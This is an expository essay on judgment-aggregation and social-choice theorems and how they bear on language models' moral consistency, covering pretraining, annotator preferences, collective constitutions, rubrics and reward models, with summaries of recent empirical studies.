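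Sampling at a temperature of 1 is like putting each separate question to an author drawn at random. If a user asks about P, Q and R in three separate conversations, the sampled answers contradict each other 48% of the time, while the most likely answers always do. But sampling also makes the verdicts unstable, since one conversation in three condemns factory farming and the rest don't.

Within a single conversation, the ideal model's answers are consistent because each answer changes the weights it gives the authors. But the answers can depend on the order of the questions. Suppose Author 1 writes 40% of the text and the other two write 30% each. If the user asks about P first, the most likely answers are "yes" to P (70%), then "yes" to Q (57%), and then "yes" to R. But if the user asks about R first, the most likely answer is "no", and the later answers will be consistent with that.

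### The lottery paradox

The theory of rational belief has a similar problem. Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets and exactly one winner. If a probability of 0.999999 is enough to accept a proposition, we should accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. Together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which is false. The philosopher Henry Kyburg published this lottery paradox in 1961.

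Douven and Romeijn (2007), in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, connected the two problems by treating voters as possible worlds. A person who gives each of three worlds a 1/3 probability of being the real one is in the same formal position as a group of three voters. The probability of a proposition corresponds to the share of voters who accept it. A threshold for belief then works like a quota for votes, and both can lead to contradictions.

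Douven and Romeijn used the parallel to prove an impossibility theorem without independence, the condition that critics of the earlier theorems find easiest to reject. It covers every "structural" rule, meaning one that uses only formal information, such as how many people support each proposition and how the groups of supporters overlap. The theorem assumes that any two members of the group disagree about something and that the agenda includes all the relevant combinations of propositions. If a structural rule ever accepts a proposition without unanimous support, and always accepts the conjunction of any two propositions it accepts, then it also accepts a contradiction.

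The example of the three authors illustrates the proof. Authors 1 and 2 accept P, Authors 1 and 3 accept Q, and Authors 2 and 3 accept "not R". These propositions are formally alike, because each has two supporters and one opponent, and each pair shares one supporter. A structural rule that accepts one must therefore accept all three, which is the contradiction in the proof.

The theorem still applies if a model accepts the most likely answer except when other likely answers jointly undermine it, provided that "undermining" is defined only by probabilities and logical relations. A rule can avoid this result by considering what the propositions say, for example by requiring more support for some kinds of claim than for others. Language models respond to content, so the theorem doesn't show that they must contradict themselves. But it suggests that no purely formal rule for turning their probabilities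 into answers can guarantee consistency without requiring certainty.

A rule can also avoid the problem by taking the propositions in a particular order. The philosopher Gilbert Harman proposed this for the lottery: after accepting that one ticket will lose, a person should update the other probabilities before considering the next ticket. Eventually the remaining tickets are too likely to win for the person to accept that another will lose. The ideal model does much the same when it answers several questions in one conversation. Critics object that the order in which a person considers propositions shouldn't affect what it is rational to believe, and the same objection applies to the model's verdict on factory farming.

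### Four conditions on a model's answers

Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, gave a general account of the step from probabilities to acceptance. They considered rules that take a person's degrees of belief and return the set of propositions the person accepts, and proved that no such rule can meet four conditions. The conditions carry over to a model's answers as follows:

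| Condition | What it means for a model | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for any coherent probabilities that training produces | The model gives reliable answers only where its probabilities happen to fit together |
| Consistency and completeness | The model answers every question yes or no and never contradicts itself | It contradicts itself or leaves questions open |
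| Independence | The answer to a question depends only on the probability of that proposition | The answer can change because the model's view on something else has changed |
| Certainty preservation | If the model is certain about everything, its answers match | On many agendas, the only other rules give the same answers whatever the probabilities are |

Picking the likeliest answer meets all of these conditions except consistency, if one leaves ties aside.

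The theorem follows from the one about strongly connected agendas, which also implies Arrow's theorem. Suppose a rule met all four conditions. One could then apply it to a group by using the share of people who accept each proposition as the degree of belief in it. The result would be an aggregation rule that satisfies independence and treats everyone alike. But on a strongly connected agenda, the only rules that satisfy independence and the other conditions are dictatorships, which don't treat everyone alike.

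P, Q and "P and Q" alone don't form such an agenda, so a lopsided rule, such as saying no to anything that isn't certain, can still work. But a chatbot's agenda isn't fixed, because users can ask about "P or Q", "P but not Q" or any other combination. Once all combinations are included, the theorem applies.

Dietrich and List consider independence the most promising condition to give up. For example, one could choose the consistent set of answers closest overall to the probabilities. In the factory-farming example, the three authors' positions tie under this rule, so a separate tie-breaker is needed to determine which position the model adopts.

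### What higher thresholds cost

Dietrich and List show that giving up completeness, so that a model can decline to answer, helps little if the accepted propositions must still include everything that follows from them. The only rule that also meets the other conditions is to accept a proposition when its probability is exactly 1. Language models normally give every possible token a nonzero probability, so a model that followed this rule would never answer anything.

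A model can accept more propositions if it doesn't have to accept everything that follows from them. It can then accept any proposition whose probability exceeds (k − 1)/k, the same threshold that works for group votes. Here k need only be the size of the largest set of propositions that can't all be true but become consistent if any one is removed. In the factory-farming example, the threshold is still 2/3. None of the pooled probabilities exceeds it, so the model would have to withhold judgment on P, Q and R.

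The threshold rises with the length of the arguments. A moral argument with nine premises, all needed for the conclusion, requires a threshold of 90%, and few contested moral claims have that much support. A compromise is to rule out only the more blatant contradictions. A threshold of 75%, for example, prevents contradictions among four or fewer propositions but allows those among five or more.

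### Do models rank moral values consistently?

These results show how pooled views could lead to contradictory verdicts, but not whether they do so in practice. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 28 assessed consistency, across similar scenarios or repeated queries. A discursive dilemma instead involves inconsistency among several logically connected propositions, so most of the available evidence is indirect.

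In the closest test, a study of rankings titled *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) described violations of seven moral principles, such as physical care, fairness and loyalty. They asked five models which of two violations was worse and read the probability of each answer directly from the model. Comparing every pair of principles takes 21 questions, which make up one choice set. Each model answered 12 sets, one for each combination of six severity levels and two option orders.

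The researchers checked whether the probabilities in each set fit a ranking, and then repeated the test after averaging each model's 12 sets:

| Requirement | Individual sets that met it | Models that met it after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least 50% of the time for every pair | 36 of 60 | 4 of 5 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time for every pair | 8 of 60 | 0 of 5 |
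| A mixture of rankings, with one drawn at random for each choice | 13 of 60 | 4 of 5 |

After averaging, the four models that passed all put physical care first and loyalty last. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1, the averaged ranking did not match that of any single set. Wasson and colleagues call this an "aggregation artifact". Aggregation here means the researchers' averaging of one model's answers, not the pooling of authors in pretraining. Averaging may also have removed noise and revealed a weak but real tendency. However, human raters judged violations of physical care to be more severe than those of loyalty at every level, which could by itself explain why physical care came first and loyalty last.

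The mixture requirement is the most useful for testing whether pooling causes inconsistency. If every author has a ranking and the model averages these rankings with fixed weights, the model's probabilities must fit a mixture of rankings. Those probabilities can still fail to fit any single ranking, as in a Condorcet cycle where each majority is 2/3. Inconsistency caused by pooling alone would therefore appear in sets that pass the mixture test but fail the 50% test.

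At most 8 of the 60 sets can have this pattern. GPT-5.2 failed the 50% test on only two sets and DeepSeek on three, while Grok passed the mixture test on three and the other two models never passed it. Since 24 sets failed the 50% test, at least 16 of these failures need another explanation. Fine-tuning might be one, because if it raised each 2/3 majority in a cycle to 90%, the probabilities would no longer fit any mixture. The authors' weights could also change from one pair of stories to the next.

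Prompt sensitivity clearly affected the results. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level, swapping the order of the two options changed either the ranking or the way the choices failed to fit a ranking. In one case, the swap moved physical care from first to second-last in Grok's ranking. People's views about which act is worse may also depend on the order, but pooling those views would not by itself explain such reversals.

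*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) found some evidence of stable preferences. Seror asked 39 models five moral questions in 161 rounds, and each round allowed only certain combinations of answers. Seven models made choices that fit a stable set of preferences better than 95% of randomly generated choices did. About two would do so by chance, so this suggests that some models are somewhat consistent, but most did not meet this threshold.

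### Contradictory answers to a question and its negation

Pooling can't easily explain a model that contradicts itself about a proposition and its negation. Each consistent author with a view accepts exactly one of the two, so the shares accepting each add up to 100% and at most one can be a majority. This makes negation a good check for other sources of inconsistency.

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman who can't afford surgery for his daughter has the chance to rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" or, in a separate prompt, "He should not rob the store". Averaged over all the dilemmas, the results were:

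| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small models with downloadable weights | 24% | 23% |
| Eight American commercial models | 25% | 66% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% |

The small models rejected most statements of both kinds. On average, the American models came closest to the 100% total that consistency requires, but they fell far short of it in the robbery case, where they agreed 40% of the time that the man should rob the store and only 2% of the time that he shouldn't.

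One can consistently reject both statements by holding that an act is permissible but not required. This is unlikely to explain much, because human annotators found that view in only 1 of 198 responses. They also found that 13% of the responses gave reasoning that contradicted the stated decision, so the forced choices exaggerate how often models truly endorsed an action. Random sampling didn't cause the inconsistency either, since it persisted when models always gave their most likely answer. The most likely explanations are therefore sensitivity to wording and poor handling of negation, and any study of discursive dilemmas would have to measure these first.

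### How wording changes moral verdicts

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, studied wording on a larger scale. They took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had four models from 2024 and 2025 decide who was at fault. They then changed the text or the instructions while keeping the conflict the same:

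| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as removing a sentence | 7.5% |
| Telling the story from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the same instructions to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Giving no instructions or answer options | 55.0% |

The models' verdicts changed in 4% to 13% of cases even when the input stayed the same. The small edits had no clear effect beyond this variation, but the other changes did.

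Verdicts that no one was at fault flipped 54% of the time when the text changed, compared with 9% for verdicts that only the other person was at fault. Models that gave varying answers to the unchanged story were also more likely to flip. A threshold would produce this pattern, because a small change in probability can reverse a verdict when the probability is close to the threshold. But a flip doesn't show whether the probability was close because the authors are divided or because the case is hard for the model to judge.

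Pooling could also explain some of the effect of point of view. A first-person forum post and a third-person story resemble texts by different people, so the model could give more weight to different authors in each case. Pooling less easily explains why moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt has an effect. A simpler explanation is that the model is sensitive to the form of the prompt, and fine-tuning might create or reduce that sensitivity.

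The last row shows that the models gave no verdict in 21% of cases when they weren't told to choose one, compared with 0.2% when they had to explain first and then choose. Part of the pressure toward completeness, meaning an answer to every question, therefore comes from the person asking.

One way to reduce disagreement in the pool is to have a model answer from a particular moral standpoint. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three fairly small models to judge scenarios as a deontologist, a utilitarian or a virtue ethicist would. For each scenario and standpoint, they translated three answers into formal logic and checked each pair for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from negligible to 78%.

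If disagreement between moral schools were the main cause of the contradictions, assigning a single school should have removed most of them, so the high rates suggest other causes. But members of the same school also disagree, and the three prompts raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the answers may have differed for good reason. Measuring how much the assigned school helped would require running the same scenarios without one.

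### Base models and fine-tuned models

If the inconsistency comes from pooling in pretraining, it should already be present in base models, which have had no further training. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) compared base models with fine-tuned versions on more than 300 topics and found that the base models were more consistent. Llama 3's base version, for example, was about 60% more consistent across related questions than the fine-tuned one. The base models were also about equally consistent on all topics, while the fine-tuned models, like the human participants, were less consistent on topics such as euthanasia than on topics such as women's rights.

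The study is weaker evidence against pooling, and for fine-tuning as the cause, than it looks, because it measured changes in probabilities, not contradictions between verdicts. If the probability of "yes" falls from 55% to 45% between two related questions, the measure registers almost no change, although the most likely answer changes from yes to no. A fall from 95% to 5% changes the answer in the same way but counts as a large inconsistency. Base models could therefore appear consistent because they spread their probability over both answers.

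Two explanations fit this result equally well: fine-tuning might introduce inconsistency of its own, or it might turn moderate, coherent probabilities into firm verdicts, exposing contradictions that pooling made possible. Moore and colleagues also found that large models were at least as consistent as the human participants, so not all of this inconsistency is unique to language models.

### A test that could separate the explanations

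Betz and Richardson's method of training models on simulated societies could settle which explanation is right. Researchers would need two societies whose authors all agree that R holds exactly if P and Q both do, and all write the same amount:

| | Dilemma society | Comparison society |
|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | accepts P, Q and R | accepts P, Q and R |
| Author 2 | accepts only P | accepts P, Q and R |
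| Author 3 | accepts only Q | rejects all three |
| Majority | accepts P and Q, rejects R | accepts P, Q and R |

Both societies split two to one on every proposition, so they have the same amount of disagreement about each sentence. Only the first has inconsistent majorities. Researchers would train a model on each society, ask about the three propositions in separate conversations with many wordings, and include the negations. They would then fine-tune both models in the same way, on unrelated subjects, and ask again. The explanations make different predictions:

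| Explanation | Where contradictions appear | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on pooled views | Mainly in the dilemma society | Giving Author 1 more than half of the text |
| Prompt sensitivity | In both societies, including between claims and their negations | Averaging over wordings before choosing an answer |
| Fine-tuning | In both societies, but mainly after fine-tuning | Using the base model |
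| Weak reasoning | In both societies | A more capable model trained on the same text |

Support for R equals Author 1's share of the text, while support for P and Q stays above one half if the other two authors write equal amounts. The contradiction should therefore disappear when Author 1's share passes 50%. None of the other explanations predicts a change at that point.

Researchers can't rewrite a commercial model's training text, but they can run a simpler check on any base model whose probabilities are available. Coherence requires the probability of R to be at least the sum of the probabilities of P and Q minus 1. If the probabilities meet this condition but the likeliest answers still contradict each other, the contradiction comes from turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers. If the probabilities don't meet it, the problem arose earlier, for example from a shift in the authors'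 weights between questions.

### Reasoning from P and Q to R

One reply is that current models don't have to settle R by voting, because a model that reasons step by step can write down P and Q and derive R from them, even if most authors reject R. This fits the theory of pooling, since only Author 1 would assert both premises, and Author 1 accepts R. Weak reasoning and voting are closely related explanations here, because a model that doesn't derive R falls back on the pooled view of it.

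The evidence that reasoning makes moral verdicts more stable is mixed. Elkins and Chun found that the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was 57% less sensitive to framing than the version without reasoning. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models and found that 19% of their verdicts still flipped, about as many as they would have expected without reasoning. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) found that reasoning made GPT-4o, an older model, more likely to give in when a prompt cited a moral authority in favor of an answer. It gave in 10% of the time without step-by-step reasoning, 32% with one or two sentences of it, and 56% with no limit on length. Wasson and colleagues tested only models with reasoning switched off, so their results don't show whether reasoning would produce steadier rankings.

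One can also start from the common view that factory farming is acceptable and infer that P or Q is false, so the verdict depends on which propositions the model treats as fixed.

A valid argument in one conversation also doesn't guarantee consistency with another. A model might give good reasons for P in one conversation and for Q in a second. In a third, when asked about R, it might argue that factory farming feeds people and so doesn't cause suffering for mere pleasure, which denies Q. Each answer would be well reasoned on its own, but the three together would still form the discursive dilemma. To test reasoning models, researchers should therefore ask about P, Q and R in separate conversations and compare the models' premises as well as their verdicts.

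## Which theorem applies at which stage of training

Pretraining mainly uses assertions by authors, which are the kind of input the judgment-aggregation theorems cover, and reward learning mainly uses annotators' comparisons of answers, which are the kind Arrow's theorem covers. But a theorem limits a stage only if its conditions make sense there. Matching theorems to these two stages also leaves out fine-tuning on example answers that people write, and training on written principles or grading rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer.

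The four kinds of training compare as follows:

| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning on written answers | Reward learning | Principles and rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Statements and comparisons in authors' texts | Example answers by annotators | Annotators' choices between answers | Votes or ratings on criteria for good answers |
| What comes out | Probabilities of tokens | Probabilities of tokens | A score for each answer | A list of criteria, then scores or verdicts on answers |
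| Universal domain | Holds, since any text will do | Holds, but hiring and instructions limit disagreement | Holds, with a small penalty on large scores | Holds for the votes, but developers screen the criteria |
| Equal weight | Fails, since people who write more count for more | Fails for the same reason | Holds for comparisons, but some people make more of them | Depends on the method |
| Independence | Holds roughly | Holds roughly | Fails | Depends on the method |
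| Collective rationality | Undefined for probabilities, can fail for yes-or-no answers | Undefined for probabilities, can fail for yes-or-no answers | Holds | Not guaranteed for the criteria, holds for scores |
| Closest theorem | Judgment theorems, and Arrow's for comparisons | Often neither, if annotators follow one set of instructions | Arrow's | Judgment theorems for choosing criteria, Arrow's for applying them |

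### Judgments and comparisons in pretraining

The judgment theorems can be relevant to pretraining even though few authors have the complete and consistent judgment sets that the theorems assume. Training produces a model from any body of text, including one whose authors are all consistent and cover the whole agenda. If no rule can meet the theorems' conditions for such authors, no rule can meet them for every possible body of text. Silence and inconsistency affect how often a troublesome pattern of views comes up, but the theorems are not about frequency.

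Independence is a more serious problem. A neural network stores what it learns in shared parameters, so text about one claim can change its predictions about another. For example, in Krestnikov's main experiments, the largest model assigned different probabilities to correct solutions depending on whether the errors in the wrong solutions were random or followed a rule.

A theorem that assumes independence doesn't strictly apply to such a network, but a discursive dilemma can arise without exact independence. In the factory-farming example, support is 67% for both P and Q and 33% for R. The most likely answers contradict each other as long as the model's probabilities are within about 17 percentage points of these figures. In Betz and Richardson's simulations, the gap between probability and support was typically 10 to 15 points for sentences that most authors had addressed. Generalising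 from one claim to another could remove the contradiction, but only by moving the probabilities further than this typical gap.

Pretraining text also contains many comparisons. Some authors write that factory farming is worse than hunting, others that hunting is worse than wearing fur. If their rankings combine into a Condorcet cycle, a model that gives the most likely answer about each pair will reproduce the cycle. Dietrich and List translate such comparisons into propositions on a strongly connected agenda, so Arrow's theorem is as relevant to them as the judgment theorems are to P, Q and R.

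### One view, many annotators

Fine-tuning on written answers uses the same loss function as pretraining, so the output is again a set of probabilities. The input is different because developers choose the writers and tell them what to write. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which the researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". Their instructions guided annotators both in writing example answers and in choosing between answers. The researchers also tested how well applicants agreed with them, with 75% as a soft cut-off, and rated the applicants' sample answers to sensitive prompts.

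Universal domain still formally holds, since the same training would work on any answers, but in practice most of the disagreement never reaches the training data. If the annotators succeed in imitating the researchers, they all express one view, and neither family of theorems limits the result much. The researchers may disagree among themselves, but they have to settle that before they write the instructions.

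### What an annotator's choice expresses

The data look the same whether someone who picks an answer simply likes it, judges it to be better, or provides evidence about which answer is right.

Dietrich and List discuss part of this problem in a footnote. Their derivation of Arrow's theorem treats a preference for x over y as a belief that x is better than y, but one might object that preferences are more like desires than beliefs. For instance, an annotator may enjoy the answer about nutrition while thinking that the one condemning factory farming is better. Dietrich and List reply that one can instead read the proposition as "x is socially preferred to y". An individual's judgment set then contains the propositions that the person desires, while the collective set contains society's preferences.

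The theorem still applies under this reply because its logic stays the same, but the aggregation rule now does something different. On the first reading, the rule combines opinions about which answer is better, and those opinions can be mistaken. On the second, it combines individual wishes into a social preference, so developers who overrule an annotator can't justify doing so by saying the annotator got the answer wrong.

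Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' views to new cases, provide evidence, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. The evidence can be about a fact or about what a community thinks. These roles call for different ways of combining choices, and they also affect how much Arrow's theorem matters:

| Role of the annotators | What the reward model should learn from, according to Coyne | Relevance of Arrow's theorem |
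|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' views | Usually the majority's choice, with disagreement treated as noise | Low, because there is one view to reconstruct |
| Evidence about a fact | Usually the majority's choice | Low, because the aim is accuracy and experts may deserve more weight |
| Evidence about a community's views | The percentages | Low for the survey itself, higher once developers derive a single policy from it |
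| Authority | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as the usual starting point | High, because the conditions describe a fair collective decision |

According to Coyne, the right role for annotators depends on what standard, if any, settles the question, which makes the choice "effectively a metaethical question". If there is a fact about whether factory farming is wrong, annotators can provide evidence of it. If reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, Coyne considers it inappropriate to treat annotators' judgments as evidence. Two developers with the same data and reward models could therefore reasonably disagree about whether Arrow's theorem is a problem for them.

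Many datasets probably mix these roles. Coyne points out that OpenAI's 2022 instructions asked annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't specify whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own. Neither family of theorems applies cleanly when some annotators report what they like and others report what they believe, even though a reward model will fit their combined choices without difficulty.

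Some choices may express no view at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without having an opinion or formed one on the spot. People also understand questions differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and each can be consistent. Arrow's theorem doesn't address these cases because it assumes that everyone starts with a complete and transitive ordering.

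Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets of human feedback and found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's classification of harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close majorities, so the 18.6% figure doesn't measure how many of the original classifications were meaningless. The researchers also accept that many comparisons reflect stable preferences, particularly when one answer is clearly better.

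Preference datasets can also hide indifference. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that they rarely let annotators report it. Forced choices fit the version of Arrow's theorem that Dietrich and List derive, which doesn't allow ties, but only because indifferent annotators have to invent a preference.

### A constitution as an agenda

Written principles are propositions about how a model should behave, so choosing them from many people's views is judgment aggregation, even though it happens after pretraining. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues trained a model on a constitution based on public input. About 1,000 American adults proposed statements and voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on a selection of them. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

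An algorithm sorted the voters into two opinion groups by their votes on all the statements. It then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement, a measure called group-aware consensus. For example, a statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723.

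The rule satisfies anonymity, since it doesn't matter who casts which votes, but some votes have more influence than others. One group was nearly twice as large as the other, so one vote in the smaller group changed that group's rate nearly twice as much.

Independence holds only roughly. Suppose there are two equally large groups and 86% of all voters agree with a statement. If 86% of each group agrees, the score is 0.74 and the statement is included. If one group agrees unanimously and the other at 72%, the score is 0.72 and the statement is excluded. The same votes on the statement could produce either result, depending on how voters are grouped, and the grouping depends on votes on other statements. A statement can also be excluded because other statements score higher.

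The constitution doesn't satisfy completeness, because leaving out a principle doesn't mean adopting its opposite. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently of the others, but the high cut-off gives some protection against contradictions. A score of 0.723 corresponds to 85% agreement in both groups, or to a higher average if the groups' rates differ. By the (k − 1)/k threshold for group votes, this level of agreement rules out any contradiction among six or fewer accepted statements. This holds only if voters are consistent and those who vote on each statement are representative of their group.

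For example, the researchers started the vote with statements of their own. One put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Someone who agrees with one should reject the other, so under these assumptions the two can't both have met the cut-off.

Practical conflicts between principles are harder to prevent. The constitution favours the response that is most "unbiased and objective" and also the one that least endorses cruelty. These principles are consistent, but they may favour different answers about factory farming if factory farming is cruel. The agenda did not include whether it is cruel, so people who disagree about that can still agree on every principle. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this gap between principles and their application, and they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

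Preference aggregation then reappears when the model applies the constitution. The researchers reworded each statement as an instruction that begins "Choose the response that", so each principle now works like a voter who ranks answers. Take the three answers from the earlier Condorcet cycle: A condemns factory farming, B sets out the arguments on each side, and C talks about nutrition. Three of the constitution's principles could plausibly rank them as follows:

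| Principle | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least endorses cruelty | A | B | C |
| Reflects all sides | B | C | A |
| Is clear and concise | C | A | B |

The three principles can therefore produce a cycle even when the voters agree on all of them. Arrow's theorem then limits the rules for combining the principles' rankings, with the principles, which are sentences, taking the place of voters.

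### Rubrics and the price of consistency

A rubric is usually narrower than a constitution because it sets criteria for answering a particular question. In *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI describe a dataset of such criteria. About 1,000 people from 19 countries rated criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own.

The full version of the dataset keeps conflicting criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include relevant Islamic context. The core version keeps up to four of the highest-rated, mutually compatible criteria. This makes the criteria consistent but gives up independence, because a criterion can now be dropped for conflicting with a higher-rated one.

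This had little effect on predictive accuracy. When people ranked new answers, the scores from both versions predicted individual choices slightly more than 60% of the time. The full version matched the crowd's combined ranking on 75% of pairs and the core version on 76%. But the three answers to each question were an original and two rewrites, so they may seldom have differed on the criteria in conflict. The test is therefore weak evidence about questions on which people want fundamentally different answers.

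The full version also departs from equal weight. It adds up the criteria that an answer satisfies, weighting each by its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. For example, a criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average.

The resulting scores always produce a consistent ranking, even when the criteria conflict. Other rubrics produce a yes or no instead. OpenAI describes checking whether a rubric's verdict on a response matches a human judgment of whether the response complies with the Model Spec, the company's written guide to how models should behave.

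Developers can also use public input to revise an existing document. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company compared the views of more than 1,000 people with its Model Spec and made changes based on where they disagreed. Editors who read the whole document can notice contradictions that a statement-by-statement vote would miss. But they then decide which public judgments to override, and without a fixed rule it is hard to check whether the theorems' conditions hold.

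### Weighing considerations and combining people

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes moral aggregation from social aggregation. Moral aggregation weighs different considerations, such as privacy and historical value, to reach a verdict. Social aggregation combines the views of different people.

Their example is a system that decides whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", a famous photograph of a naked child in the Vietnam War. They count two considerations for keeping the post and one against, and one each for and against removing it. If an option needs two considerations in its favour to be permissible, the system must keep the post. If one consideration against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible.

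Baum and Slavkovik argue that developers who ask people what they want, instead of choosing between such rules themselves, must still make moral decisions about whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They build on an argument that Seth Baum made in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

The discursive dilemma supports their argument in a way they don't discuss. Voting on P and Q and then deriving R puts social aggregation before moral aggregation, while voting directly on R reverses the order. Since the two methods give opposite verdicts on factory farming, someone has to choose the order, and asking the same people about R again won't settle which order to use.

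Baum and Slavkovik's formal model of social aggregation can't represent this choice. Their definition covers both judgments and preferences, but the model takes only people's orderings of the options as input. This matches how developers collect comparisons and lets a single account of a decision include both kinds of aggregation. However, people have already weighed the considerations by the time they give their orderings, so the model doesn't show which premises they dispute.

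### Moral judgments turned into preferences

*Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from judgments but analyses them in a framework for preferences. Each cultural group judges each possible action in a given context acceptable or unacceptable. The paper converts each group's judgments into an ordering that ranks acceptable actions above unacceptable ones and treats all other pairs as ties.

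They argue that no single model can satisfy every group, but this doesn't follow from their three assumptions, which are that each group has a consistent view, that at least two groups disagree about some action, and that the model never does anything all groups reject. Suppose one group accepts both an answer that condemns factory farming and an answer that sets out the arguments, while another group accepts only an answer that sets out the arguments. The groups disagree about the condemnation, but a chatbot that sets out the arguments satisfies both. The conclusion follows only if there is a context in which no answer is acceptable to everyone, and with that assumption it is true almost by definition.

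In their second result, Habib and colleagues assume that each of N groups accepts only one answer, a different one for each group. A model that treats the groups equally gives each answer with probability 1/N, so every group sometimes gets an answer it rejects. They cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns voters who gain by misreporting their preferences, but equal treatment is enough to explain the result.

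They also consider degrees of acceptability. Each group gives its favourite answer a value of 1 and every other answer a lower value ε. With equal probabilities, the average value to each group is

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}.$$

This average gets closer to ε as the number of groups grows. If ε is 0.1 and every group requires an average of at least 0.4, the model can satisfy three groups but not four.

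The preference framework makes these results easy to connect to reward learning. When each group accepts a different answer and the groups are equally large, every comparison splits evenly, so the reward model learns the same score for each answer. Training the language model on these scores then doesn't favour any of the answers.

But translating judgments into preferences discards information. If one group finds two answers acceptable and another finds both unacceptable, each group's ordering is a tie. Habib and colleagues criticise pairwise comparisons for hiding this difference and recommend collecting sets of acceptable answers and vetoes instead. Their main argument depends on the original judgments, because the orderings don't show whether any answer is acceptable to everyone.

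Universal acceptability is also much more demanding than Arrow's conditions, which don't require a collective decision to satisfy everyone. A single dissenting group can make universal acceptability impossible even when there is no cycle or discursive dilemma.

The judgments in *Mission Impossible* aren't logically connected either, so they don't show why a group rejects an answer. Evidence that people could eat just as well without factory farming might persuade Author 2, who disputes a description, but it would give Author 3 no reason to accept the moral principle.

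## What pretraining passes on to the reward model and the finished model

Pretraining still influences both the reward model and the finished model after annotators start comparing answers. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so it scores answers using distinctions learned from authors' texts. They also penalise the language model for drifting from its starting version, so the finished model retains averaged predictions of what those authors would write.

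### What a reward model can tell apart

The main body of the pretrained network, called the encoder, turns a prompt and an answer into features. A small final layer then computes a score from those features. Two answers with the same features get the same score, even if every annotator prefers one of them.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart compare a reward model with an ideal predictor that knows what share of annotators prefers each answer to each other one. They prove that the reward model's excess loss over this ideal splits exactly into two parts:

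$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big]}_{\text{information discarded}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{disagreement that the scores don't fit}}$$

Here p is the true share for a pair of answers, $\tilde p$ is the average share over all pairs with the same features, and $\sigma(\Delta r)$ is the share the model predicts from the difference in scores. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over pairs.

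Their example has three answers and a cycle in which each majority is 2/3. The three annotators who ranked answers about factory-farmed meat produced the same majorities. Answer A condemned the meat, B set out the arguments and C talked about nutrition. Suppose one feature records whether an answer is brief, as A and C are, and another records whether it avoids a verdict, as B and C do.

If the encoder records only brevity, A and C get the same score, so the model predicts an even split between them although two thirds of annotators prefer C. A beats B by the same margin as C loses to B, so comparisons with B also split evenly when A and C are pooled. Equal scores for all three therefore fit everything the encoder can distinguish, and all of the excess loss comes from information the encoder discarded.

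If the encoder records both features, it discards nothing. But a share of 2/3 requires a score difference of log 2, or about 0.69, so the three differences around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08. Score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. The best fit again gives all three answers the same score, and now the entire loss comes from disagreement that no scores can fit.

| | Brevity only | Both features |
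|---|---|---|
| Information discarded | 0.038 | 0 |
| Disagreement that no scores fit | 0 | 0.038 |
| Total excess loss | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Lower bound from the theorem | 0.037 | 0.012 |

These figures assume that the two answers in each comparison are independent random draws, so a third of the pairs contain the same answer twice and add no loss.

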